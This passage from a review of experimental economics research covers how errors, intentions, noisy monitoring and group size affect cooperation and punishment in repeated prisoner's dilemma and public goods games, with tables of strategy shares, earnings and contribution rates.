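| Defect first, then tit-for-tat | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

At an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 or more, about 60 percent of people used a lenient strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues count people who always cooperate as lenient. This affects the totals most in the condition without errors, where leaving those people out reduces the lenient share from 40 to 16 percent. At an error rate of 1/8 and the same payoffs, the share falls only from 63 to 57 percent.

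Some people were lenient but unforgiving. At a ratio of 2, almost half of all players waited for two or three bad rounds in a row and then stopped cooperating for good. Forgiving strategies became more common as cooperation became more valuable. But the games were too short to distinguish people who would never have cooperated again from people who would have relented after three or more rounds, so the estimated share of unforgiving players may be too high.

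Theorists had expected people to use another strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player cooperates if both made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. Two such players recover from an accident by both defecting once and then cooperating again. This strategy is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4, but the estimates provide no evidence that anyone used it at an error rate of 1/8. It requires cooperating right after both players have defected, which Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected people would find counterintuitive.

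### Which strategies earned most

To compare earnings fairly, the researchers simulated each strategy against the estimated mix of players in its condition. The averages below are points per game at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
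| Tit-for-two-tats with two rounds of retaliation | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim after two bad rounds | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Grim after three bad rounds | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Defect first, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

At the lowest ratio, constant defection earned the most and leniency did badly. At the other three ratios, the best strategy that people used was lenient. But its advantage over ordinary tit-for-tat was under 4 percent, which errors in the estimated shares could easily explain. Two tit-for-tat players also have little time to get stuck in retaliation in eight rounds.

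The evidence against giving up on a partner is much stronger. At a ratio of 4, a player who stopped cooperating for good after one defection would have earned 19 percent less than a tit-for-two-tats player, and a constant defector would have earned 29 percent less. In actual play at that ratio, the people whose play looked most like constant defection also earned about 0.9 points a round less than the others.

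At a ratio of 4, 16 percent of people defected in more than 85 percent of all their rounds. They may not have learned what cooperation would have brought them, because they had little chance to find out.

Exploiters who defect once at the start and then play leniently (last row of the table) would have earned slightly more than anyone did at a ratio of 2.5 or 4. At a ratio of 2, a similar strategy would have earned over 5 percent more than the best one in use. Hardly anyone tried either strategy or defected in every other round. Leniency therefore did well among people who rarely took advantage of it, and the experiment cannot show how long it would last if more of them learned to exploit it.

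Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016). FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as successful because it produced a significant result in the same direction as the original. This is good evidence that the original result was not a fluke, but a single yes-or-no test does not separately confirm the strategy shares or the ranking of earnings.

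### Seeing intentions and announcing them

If people are lenient because they cannot tell accidents from deliberate defections, they should have less need for leniency when they can see their partner's intentions. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this by showing players both their partner's intended and actual moves. They used the lowest and highest ratios from the 2012 experiment, with the same error rate (1/8) and chance of another round. Only 128 of the study's 338 participants were new, because the data for the hidden-intention conditions and the error-free condition at the higher ratio came from the 2012 experiment.

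| Ratio | Errors and information | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Cooperative strategies using at most the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no errors | 49% | 15% | 75% |
| 1.5 | errors, intentions visible | 60% | 28% | 74% |
| 1.5 | errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| 4 | no errors | 78% | 42% | 77% |
| 4 | errors, intentions visible | 75% | 55% | 81% |
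| 4 | errors, intentions hidden | 59% | 66% | 43% |

Showing players their partners' intended moves restored cooperation to about the level of games without errors. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players' next moves matched the intention 82 percent of the time. Players who saw intentions also used simpler strategies, which suggests that those who couldn't see them had been looking further back at past moves to work out what their partners meant.

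Doubt about a partner's intentions explains only part of the leniency. When players could see those intentions, they still overlooked 55 percent of deliberate defections at a ratio of 4 (fourth column). Many people apparently give a partner a second chance even when they know the first defection was deliberate.

A minority also responded to outcomes. At the lower ratio, about 15 percent of players used a strategy that treated accidental defections like deliberate ones. At the higher ratio, about 19 percent forgave partners who tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

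In most real disputes, people can say what they intended but can't prove it. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players send a message, true or false, about the move they had intended. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The experiment's two sets of payoffs, shown on the team's conference poster, match the ratios of 2 and 1.5 in the 2012 study. Messages raised cooperation at the higher ratio and lowered it at the lower one. The team concludes that talk helps only when people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

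In separate experiments at a ratio of 1.5, reliable information about intentions raised cooperation from 32 to 60 percent, while messages that nobody could check reduced it. Reliable information makes cooperation an equilibrium again because players can retaliate against deliberate defections alone, which they cannot dependably do with unverified messages.

### Errors in what players see

Observation noise is closer to the false reports in the public goods experiments. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared accurate information with noisy public and private signals in one two-player game. Their 2015 working paper describes 206 people at New York University who played games with a 90 percent chance of another round and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.8. In the noisy conditions, each signal was wrong one time in ten. Both players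 saw the signals about both of them when signals were public, but each saw only the signal about the other player when they were private.

| Information | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy, public signals | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy, private signals | 61% | 46% |

Noise did not reduce cooperation in this experiment. Cooperation was significantly higher with public signals than with accurate information (p < 0.01), but this is not a general finding, since Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) used a different kind of public signal and found that cooperation fell as noise increased. The 12-point gap between public and private signals could be due to chance.

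The main cooperative strategies were all lenient under both implementation noise and observation noise, but none was lenient when information was accurate. Players with private signals were less forgiving than players with public ones.

When signals are private, players cannot succeed by being consistently strict or consistently lenient. Suppose Ann believes that Ben cooperates unless he gets a bad report about her. A bad report about Ben must then be a mistake, and he does not know that she received it. If she retaliates, he will probably see a defection and retaliate in turn, so she does better to ignore the report. But if she ignored every bad report, Ben could defect without punishment.

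One theoretical solution is for players to respond to bad reports only some of the time. The response must be just strong enough that the other player gains nothing by defecting. For strategies that depend only on the latest report, the required difference between the chance of cooperating after a good report and after a bad one is

required difference = cost / (benefit × continuation probability × (1 − 2 × error rate))

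In this experiment, the required difference is 29 percentage points with accurate information and 37 points with an error rate of 10 percent. Players should therefore respond more strongly when reports are less accurate, as with deterrent fines. Aoyagi and colleagues found the opposite, and they cite a similar result from Matsushima and Toyama (2013), whose players had private signals and responded more strongly to more accurate ones. The Bonn public goods players had the same tendency. Because lenient players respond to more than the latest report, this formula does not fully test whether they deterred defection.

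### When rewards are noisy

Bereby-Meyer and Roth had earlier found, in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (2006), that noisy payoffs hinder cooperation. They had 198 people play 20 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each, with a new partner for each game. Some earned a fixed sum for each outcome, such as 10.5 cents when both cooperated. Others got a lottery ticket with the same average value, in this case a 10.5 percent chance of winning a dollar. People with fixed payoffs learned to cooperate in the early rounds of each game, while those with lottery payoffs hardly learned to cooperate.

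Bereby-Meyer and Roth argue that random rewards slow learning of any kind. In a second experiment, 172 people changed partners after every round, so that selfish players would learn to defect. Cooperation fell to about 10 percent within 20 rounds when payoffs were fixed, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when they were random. Players with fixed payoffs who also saw the results of irrelevant lotteries behaved like those in the ordinary fixed-payoff condition, so the extra information did not cause the slowdown. In the repeated game, slow learning by some players also slows others, because a player has less to gain from cooperating while others are still defecting.

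Rand and colleagues found no such slowdown when players could see intentions, even though accidents made their payoffs random too. They suspected the wording used to describe the noise mattered, and asked 96 people online to judge a bad outcome that followed a cooperative choice. On a seven-point scale, people rated the outcome as less intentional when the instructions described an error (2.3) than when the instructions described a lottery (3.3). The two experiments also differed in whether games had a known last round and whether one accident affected both players' earnings, so the wording may be only part of the explanation.

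## Group size and noise

With more than two players, withdrawing cooperation also hurts the members who are still contributing, and they may then stop too. Noise makes this more likely, because in most rounds some members of a large group are wrongly recorded as not contributing, even when everybody does. Theory suggests that large groups therefore need penalties aimed at individuals. Experimenters have measured the effects of noise and of group size separately, but there is little evidence on how the two combine.

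### Tolerating a few bad records

Players who cannot fine each other could use a threshold strategy. Each player contributes if at most *t* of the others had a bad record in the last round, and otherwise keeps the money. With two players and *t* = 0, this is tit-for-tat.

Suppose ten players all contribute, but the record shows each contribution as no contribution 10 percent of the time. Each player sees the records of the nine others, so a player who tolerates no bad records will withdraw in 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 percent, of rounds. A player who tolerates one bad record will withdraw in 23 percent of rounds, and a player who tolerates two will withdraw in 5 percent.

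Tolerance also protects free-riders. The table shows how often a contributor withdraws if some of the other nine players never contribute and are always recorded correctly.

| Bad records tolerated | No free-riders | One free-rider | Two free-riders | Three free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 23% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 19% | 52% | 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |

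If everyone tolerates two bad records, a single free-rider goes unpunished about four times in five. To see whether free-riding pays, take the usual endowment of 20 tokens and return of 0.4. A player gains 12 tokens by keeping the 20, and loses 8 for each other player who withdraws in the next round. Free-riding raises each of the nine others' chance of withdrawing by about 13 percentage points, so

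expected loss in the next round = 9 × 0.134 × 8 = 9.6 tokens

This expected loss is less than the 12 tokens gained, so free-riding is profitable for anyone who looks only one round ahead. If everyone tolerates only one bad record, the expected loss rises to about 25 tokens, which is enough to deter free-riding, but contributors then withdraw by mistake in almost a quarter of rounds.

Mistaken withdrawals can also spread. If all ten players see the same public records and tolerate two bad ones, nobody withdraws until at least three players have bad records at once, which happens in 7 percent of rounds. When exactly three players have bad records, the seven with good records all withdraw. In the next round everyone sees at least six real defections, and the whole group stops contributing. Under this rule, it never starts again, because each player keeps seeing nine others who do not contribute.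 The group would cooperate for about 14 rounds on average before collapsing, and would have a 3 percent chance of lasting 50 rounds.

With private reports, players make their mistakes at different times. At least one of the ten withdraws in 42 percent of rounds, but usually only one or two withdraw at once. After one player withdraws, an average of about 1.7 players withdraw in the next round, so the number of withdrawals tends to grow. In both cases the group needs not only leniency but also forgiveness, such as an agreement to resume contributing after a few rounds.

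If players can follow each other's records over time, they can be lenient towards each person instead of counting bad records across the group. For example, they could withdraw only when the same player has had a bad record twice in a row, as in tit-for-two-tats. In a fully cooperative group of ten, each player would withdraw by mistake in about 9 percent of rounds, slightly more often than if they tolerated any two bad records. They would catch a permanent free-rider by the second round, but, as in the two-player game, someone who defected every other round would usually escape.

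### Whether the benefit is shared out

The effect of adding players also depends on what happens to each player's return. Some goods, such as a weather forecast, are worth as much to each person however many others use them. In a game that models this kind of good, the marginal per-capita return stays the same as the group grows, so the total return on each token rises. Other goods, such as the catch from a lake, have to be divided, so the total return stays the same and each player's share shrinks.

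The next table compares the ten-player group with two groups of 100. In the first, each player still gets 0.4 per token. In the second, each token still returns 4 tokens in total, so each player gets 0.04. A player in a group of 100 would have to tolerate 15 bad records to keep mistaken withdrawals as rare as in the group of ten.

| | 10 players, return 0.4 | 100 players, return 0.4 | 100 players, return 0.04 |
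|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records tolerated | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Mistaken withdrawals | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Extra chance that each other player withdraws if one player free-rides | 13 points | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Gain from free-riding | 12 | 12 | 19.2 |
| Expected loss in the next round | 9.6 | 21 | 2.1 |

One free-rider is much harder to notice among 100 people, so each of the others reacts less. If the marginal return stays fixed as the group grows, the threat of a general withdrawal still becomes stronger, because there are so many more contributions to lose. The threat almost disappears if the total return is fixed instead. Anyone who claims, from theory or experiments, that large groups find it harder to cooperate therefore has to specify which return was fixed.

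### What theory predicts for large groups

Boyd and Richerson (1988) used an evolutionary model to study reciprocity in sizable groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, cite that study among work suggesting that cooperation in repeated games is harder to sustain as groups grow. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), including Richerson, write in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that existing models suggest altruistic cooperation among unrelated people is evolutionarily stable only in small groups.

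Cooperation can be hard to sustain in large groups even without errors. Suppose half of a population are strict reciprocators, who contribute only as long as everybody else does, and the rest never contribute. In a randomly formed pair, a reciprocator has a 50 percent chance of meeting another reciprocator. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are reciprocators is 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500. More tolerant reciprocators would keep contributing in more groups, but they would also support more free-riders.

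In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome that is partly random, and errors are independent across players. For example, a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects by accident. Every outcome is possible whatever a player does, so errors can go both ways. All players then see a public signal that depends only on these outcomes, such as a full list of them, a total or a market price. Payoffs stay within fixed limits as the group grows, which is closer to a fixed total return than to a fixed marginal return.

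They prove that cooperation is impossible when the following ratio is very large:

(1 − *δ*) × *N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of players and *δ* is a measure of how much the future matters, such as the continuation probability. A game with continuation probability *δ* lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average. *C* is the signal's channel capacity, a measure from information theory of how much the signal can reveal about the players' outcomes in one round. Larger groups therefore need more informative signals, longer relationships or both.

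Without errors, an alarm that goes off whenever anyone defects could sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each player knows that defecting would set it off. But if each of 100 players defects by accident 10 percent of the time, the alarm stays silent in only about one round in 38,000, so it provides almost no information about any particular player. When players make such errors, a group can sustain cooperation using a signal with a fixed number of possible values, such as a price rounded to the nearest cent, only if the expected length of the game grows at least in proportion to the number of players. Private signals do not get around this limit, which depends on the total amount of information and not on who has it.

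Group size matters much less if the group monitors each member separately. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of ratings on eBay and Airbnb, where the amount of information grows with the number of people rated. Monitoring fewer members can also work if the group checks a random selection each round and punishes only those who fail. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such random audits come close to the best any group could do with the same amount of information.

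Suppose a group audits one member in ten each round, with one contribution in ten misrecorded as a defection and no missed defections. A free-rider then has a 10 percent chance of failing an audit each round, and a contributor has a 1 percent chance. To deter free-riding, the fine has to be about 11 times the gain from it, whether the group has ten players or a thousand. Mistaken fines would cost each contributor an average of only about a ninth of that gain per round. The group needs some way to impose such a large fine, perhaps by excluding the person for several rounds.

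Collective punishment does far worse in this model. The most effective kind again uses a threshold, punishing everyone if too few players have good outcomes. The threat must meet two conditions. The chance that one player's defection triggers the punishment, multiplied by the size of the punishment, must be at least as large as the gain from defecting. The chance that the punishment happens even when everyone cooperates, multiplied by its size, must be no larger than what the players have to lose. So one player's effect on the chance of punishment cannot be too small compared with the chance of punishment by mistake.

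In the earlier example, that ratio is about 2.5 with ten players and 0.7 with 100. A more lenient threshold would raise it, because mistaken punishments become rare faster than one player's influence shrinks. But as the group grows, the threshold has to become so lenient that punishment almost never happens. Only an enormous punishment could then deter anyone, and the players' future earnings limit its size. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the expected length of the game would have to grow almost exponentially with the number of players, even if everyone sees every outcome perfectly.

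They compare this result with David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. They also describe a large group that does cooperate, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 members called the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers. The federation checks each member's sales and can fine violators or impound their syrup. Fear that cheating would set off a price war does not seem to be why members comply.

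*Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that a few people who will never contribute can make voluntary provision of a public good impossible in a large population, even if the group can reward contributors alone. The theorem applies when non-contributors can secure more than the population's average payoff. One more non-contributor makes little difference in a large population, so anyone could do better than average by copying them. For the others to keep contributing, they would also have to earn more than average, but not everyone can be above average. An earlier version of the paper (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) adds that provision is possible if the group can penalise non-contributors.

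These theorems limit what self-interested players could sustain in very large groups. They do not predict when a group of ten will fail, and laboratory subjects often contribute or punish when it isn't in their financial interest. The assumption of independent errors also matters, because Sugaya and Wolitzky's first limit no longer tightens as the group grows if one accident, such as bad weather, affects everybody's outcome.

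### Experiments with accurate information

*Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) collects earlier public goods experiments that varied group size but kept the marginal return fixed, and adds a new one. The table shows average contributions as a share of the endowment, listed in the same order as the group sizes.

| Experiment | Marginal return | Group sizes | Average contributions |
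|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) | 0.3 | 4, 10, 40, 100 | 18%, 26%, 44%, 40% |
| Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) | 0.75 | 4, 10, 40, 100 | 43%, 44%, 39%, 38% |
| Carpenter (2007) | 0.375 | 5, 10 | 37%, 54% |
| Carpenter (2007) | 0.75 | 5, 10 | 50%, 70% |
| Weimann and colleagues (2012 working paper) | 0.02 | 60, 100 | 11%, 13% |
| Weimann and colleagues (2012 working paper) | 0.04 | 60, 100 | 20%, 23% |
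| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.3 | 4, 8 | 11%, 23% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 2, 3, 4, 8 | 72%, 55%, 65%, 49% |

Larger groups generally contributed more when the marginal return was low, but the results were mixed when it was high. Some of the differences are uncertain because there were few independent groups. Carpenter's 210 subjects, for example, formed only 13 independent groups. The differences he found are large and are significant in a regression on individual choices, but not when each group counts as one observation.

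Larger groups in these experiments also had much more to gain from contributing. At a marginal return of 0.3, four players together get back 1.2 tokens for each token contributed, while 100 players get back 30. People who care about the other players therefore have more reason to contribute in the larger group, even though it costs them just as much.

In the 1994 experiment, there happen to be two pairs of conditions in which the smaller and larger groups have the same total return. Groups of four with a marginal return of 0.75 and groups of ten with 0.3 both get back a total of 3 tokens per token contributed. The groups of four contributed 43 percent and the groups of ten 26 percent. Groups of 40 with a marginal return of 0.75 and groups of 100 with 0.3 both get back 30 tokens, and they contributed 39 and 40 percent. When the same total return is divided among more players, moving from four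 players to ten may reduce contributions considerably, while moving from 40 to 100 may make little difference. The researchers did not design the experiment for these comparisons, which rest on a small number of groups.

Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment helps explain the mixed results. Their 364 students in Nottingham played ten rounds in fixed groups and saw what each of the others had contributed. When the marginal return was low, initial contributions were higher in groups of eight than in groups of four (52 percent against 40), and contributions then fell in both. When the return was high, groups of every size started between 71 and 77 percent, but contributions fell faster in the larger groups. Greater benefits for others may raise initial contributions, and larger groups may find it harder to sustain them. The overall difference between pairs and groups of eight was clear (p = 0.004),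 while groups of three contributed less than groups of four, probably by chance.

A later article by Weimann and colleagues (2019) used groups of 8, 60 and 100. Diederich and colleagues (2016) put 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 or 100 and found that larger groups contributed more. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) report in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* that this difference was significant.

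Larger groups cooperate less when the total benefit of cooperating doesn't grow with group size. Nosenzo and colleagues cite two experiments from the 1970s that held constant both the private cost of cooperating and its benefit to the whole group. Marwell and Schmitt compared groups of two and three players, and Bonacich and colleagues compared groups of three, six and nine. Both found less cooperation in larger groups. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* reports an online experiment in which cooperators paid 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents, shared by everyone else in the group. Fewer people cooperated in groups of eleven than in pairs (p = 0.040). Participants played only once, so the difference cannot have come from retaliation or cooperation breaking down over time.

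Grujić and colleagues (2012) had groups of two to five play repeated dilemmas. Cooperation in pairs fell at first and then rose above 80 percent, unlike in the larger groups. But Nosenzo and colleagues list this experiment among those that did not keep private and social incentives constant, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from group size alone.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann controlled the incentives more tightly. In groups of every size, players earned 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. In the basic version, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Between these extremes, earnings depended on the share of the others who cooperated. As a result, the smallest continuation probability at which selfish players can sustain cooperation was the same for every group size. In an ordinary public goods game with a fixed total return, the temptation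 to free-ride instead grows with group size.

In each session, people played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, and new groups formed for every game. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and games lasted about a minute on average. Players saw what share of the others were cooperating but not who had defected, so the only way to retaliate was to stop cooperating with everyone. Across all versions of the game, cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine.

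Most of the cooperation in groups of four or more disappeared within the first minute. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate with practice, but larger groups did not improve. Groups of three cooperated 45 percentage points more in the last seven games than in the first seven. Cooperation was lower and group size mattered less in versions with a stronger temptation to defect or a larger loss for lone cooperators.

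Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of size to doubt about what the others will do. Suppose each player either cooperates until someone defects or always defects. In the basic version, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player thinks that each of the others will cooperate with a probability of at least

*p* = ((1 − *δ*) / *δ*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

The researchers treat each tenth of a second as a round, which gives a *δ* of about 0.998. The required probability is then 0.2 percent in pairs and 45 percent in groups of nine. Nobody reacts within a tenth of a second, so the real requirements were probably higher. With one-second rounds, they would be about 2 percent in pairs and 60 percent in groups of nine. Doubt of this kind can spoil cooperation even when players see every choice correctly, and noise would presumably add to that doubt. The researchers' evidence comes from only three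 sessions of the basic design, with the same people playing in groups of every size.

Experiments on competing firms show a similar pattern. Firms can collude to keep prices high, and if one cheats, the others can usually retaliate only by competing harder against everyone. Nosenzo and colleagues report that Huck and colleagues (2004) found some collusion in markets with two firms but increasingly competitive behaviour as the number of firms rose to five. Several experiments on price competition also found higher prices with two firms than with three or four.

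### Combining size and noise

An experiment would have to vary group size and noise within the same design to measure how size changes the effect of noise. Sugaya and Wolitzky wrote in 2026 that more systematic evidence on cooperation in large groups with imperfect monitoring would be valuable. They cite an experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), which included a public-monitoring condition and found that larger groups cooperated less. Another experiment used 360 versions of the public goods game and varied group size from 2 to 20.

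Comparing separate experiments cannot isolate how group size changes the effect of noise. Ambrus and Greiner ran one experiment with groups of three and another with groups of five, in the same laboratory and with the same error rate. Under individual punishment, groups of three lost about 46 percent of the possible gain from cooperation to noise, while groups of five lost only 11 percent. Group size may not explain the difference, because the two games also differed in length, in the return and in whether players could track each other's records. The groups of five also had less to lose, since they achieved only 15 percent of the possible gain with accurate information. The groups of four in Bonn and the groups of three in Sydney differ in just as many ways.

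For now, the effect of noise in large groups has to be inferred, but false accusations certainly become more common. If one contribution in ten is misrecorded, the public record of a cooperative group of ten contains at least one false accusation in 65 percent of rounds, compared with 27 percent for a group of three. If players receive private reports instead, a group of ten produces 90 reports a round, and nine of them are false on average.

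Whether this leads to more mistaken fines depends on how people share the punishing. In the earlier four-player example, fines totaling about 13 tokens were enough to deter free-riding, so each of the other three players could fine the free-rider a little over 4. In a group of ten with the same return, each of the other nine could fine 1.5, and the average loss from mistaken fines would be the same as in the group of four. But if each of the nine fined as heavily as players in the group of four, contributors would lose three times as much to mistaken fines. Players might also leave the punishing to others, so that free-riders escaped. The experiments on noisy punishment do not show which would happen.

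Larger groups could filter out errors better by voting if each member receives a separate report. With nine voters and one report in ten wrong, a majority would wrongly accuse a contributor about once in 1,100 rounds.

Group penalties probably become less useful as groups grow. Under the rule in the Essex experiment, everyone is penalized if one member fails to contribute. If each member failed by accident 1 percent of the time, a group of four that always meant to cooperate would be penalized in about 4 percent of rounds, and a group of 100 in about 63 percent. A more lenient target would reduce these mistaken penalties but let some free-riders escape, as the threshold strategies do. Sugaya and Wolitzky propose testing their prediction that targeted penalties work much better than collective ones in large groups, even when the group has little information about its members.

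## How far the results depend on the game and on who plays

Even when players see every contribution correctly, the option to punish can raise a group's earnings in one version of the public goods game and lower them in another. It can also work with students in one city but not elsewhere. Most of the experiments described so far varied one or two features of a game and recruited students at a single university, so their results may partly reflect the game and the participants chosen.

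### One experiment with 360 versions of the game

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features of the game at once. A longer preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), gives the details. The 7,100 participants took part online and for money. Most came from the United States, Britain or Canada through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Everyone received 20 coins a round, and the other features varied as follows:

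| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Players | 2 to 20 |
| Rounds | 1 to 30 |
| Marginal per-capita return | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contributions | any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where the money starts | with the player, or in the common fund |
| Chat window | yes or no |
| Others' earnings | visible or hidden |
| Identity of punishers and rewarders | visible or hidden |
| Number of rounds | known or unknown |
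| Punishment | available or not |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Damage per coin spent on punishing | 1 to 4 coins |
| Rewards | available or not |
| Benefit per coin spent on rewarding | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

The researchers paired each design that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not. They first ran 335 games to look for patterns, spreading the designs evenly over the whole range of possibilities and running each one once. They then tested those patterns in 417 games using 20 new designs, which they chose at random and announced in advance. Between 8 and 12 groups played each new design with punishment, and a similar number played it without.

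To compare games with different stakes, Alsobay and colleagues calculated normalized efficiency, the share of the possible gain from cooperation that a group achieves. In the four-player example, a group that averages 26 tokens scores 0.5, because 26 is halfway between the 20 tokens for no contributions and the 32 for full contributions. The simpler ratio of actual to maximum earnings would be 0.81 for that group and 0.63 for a group in which nobody contributed. Normalized efficiency can rise above 1 if players reward each other. In one game, 15 players used the chat window to organise a ring in which they spent all their coins on rewarding each other. Their normalized efficiency was 27, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

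| | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Efficiency without punishment | Efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On average, punishment therefore raised contributions but made groups poorer. The efficiency loss was clear in the first wave (p = 0.005) and borderline in the second (p = 0.056). Even without punishment, these players contributed a lot, compared with 46 percent of the endowment in Bonn and 28 percent in Sydney when information was accurate. This left less free-riding for fines to correct, which may be one reason the gains from punishment did not cover its cost.

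The effect of punishment varied widely between designs. The researchers sorted the first wave's designs into 20 clusters of similar designs. Punishment raised efficiency by 43 percent, from 0.56 to 0.80, in the cluster where it did best, and lowered it by 44 percent, from 0.78 to 0.44, in the cluster where it did worst. In the second wave, the effects ranged from a gain of 29 percent to a loss of 44 percent.

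These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates are partly due to chance. The worst cluster in the first wave contained only 13 games, and its loss of 0.34 had a standard error of 0.22. Only two of the 20 clusters had effects more than twice their standard error, one positive and one negative. In each wave, sampling error would account for about two-thirds of the variation between estimates. A standard calculation from the published cluster estimates suggests that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.07, although individual designs may differ more than clusters do. Chance alone would rarely produce this much variation (p < 0.01 in a permutation test for each wave), so the effect of punishment does depend on the game, but the typical difference between games is much smaller than the headline range.

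### What predicted whether punishment helped

Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on the first wave, then used them to predict how much groups with punishment would earn in each of the 20 new designs, given the features of the game and the earnings of groups without punishment. They asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. The researchers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the first-wave average.

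| Forecast | Typical error, in percentage points of maximum earnings | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical model | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Average forecast by the public | 6.4 | 0.05 |
| Average forecast by academics | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| First-wave average for every game | 6.6 | 0 |
| No effect of punishment | 7.1 | −0.16 |

The academics' pooled forecast was hardly better than guessing the same value for every design. This is a reason not to rely on intuition about whether punishment would work in a new setting, but it is weak evidence about expertise. The researchers did not pay the academics, whose median forecast took about half a minute. Only six of the academics were recruited through direct invitations to people who had published on public goods games. The model predicted better than the academics, but with only 20 designs the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

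Whether players could chat mattered most. Randomly shuffling this feature among the new designs raised the best model's error by 60 percent, compared with 18 percent for where the money started, 11.5 percent for the number of rounds and 4.6 percent for the availability of rewards. Chat ranked first in all five models the researchers tried. In the best model's predictions, it consistently made punishment more effective. Players who can talk may agree on what to expect from each other and whom to fine, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

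Punishment worked better in longer games only when players could talk, and the benefit of a longer game was smaller when they could see each other's earnings. This is somewhat at odds with Gächter, Renner and Sefton, who changed only the length of the game and found that punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds. The longest games here had 30 rounds, so players may have needed more time. Putting the money in the common fund at the start made punishment work better if players could withdraw any amount, but worse if they had to take all or nothing.

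The damage done per coin spent on punishment hardly helped to predict the results. But in Sydney, heavier penalties raised earnings both with and without noise. The two results may be compatible, because the strong penalty in Sydney took 6 tokens for each token spent, while the maximum in this experiment was 4. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that their model's estimate of how this damage affects the results may reflect chance patterns in the data.

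The researchers discuss every feature that was important or had a consistent direction, and group size is not among them either. This does not mean that large groups cooperate as easily as small ones, because the models predicted earnings in games with punishment and already included as an input how well similar groups did without it. Larger groups also had more to gain from contributing, because the researchers chose each marginal return from between the lowest value at which contributing benefits the group and 0.7. At the midpoint of that range, a contributed coin returned a total of 1.2 coins to a pair and 7.5 coins to a group of 20.

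Observation noise was not one of the 14 features. Everyone always saw what each of the others had contributed, so the average loss from punishment arose without any noise. The experiment therefore cannot show how much accurate information matters compared with chat or the length of the game, or whether chat would still help if free-riders could blame a faulty report.

The main noise experiments also cover only a small part of this range of games. Their players could not talk, and punishment tends to do worse without communication anyway. Noise might do less harm in groups that can discuss a suspicious report, or false excuses might make discussion useless. Researchers could test this by adding the error rate to the experiment as a fifteenth feature. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one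 of the experiment's researchers, sees a large gap between these games and real settings, and advises policymakers to run such an experiment in the setting they care about.

### The same game in different societies

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world, including the Bonn students whose results Grechenig and colleagues used for comparison.

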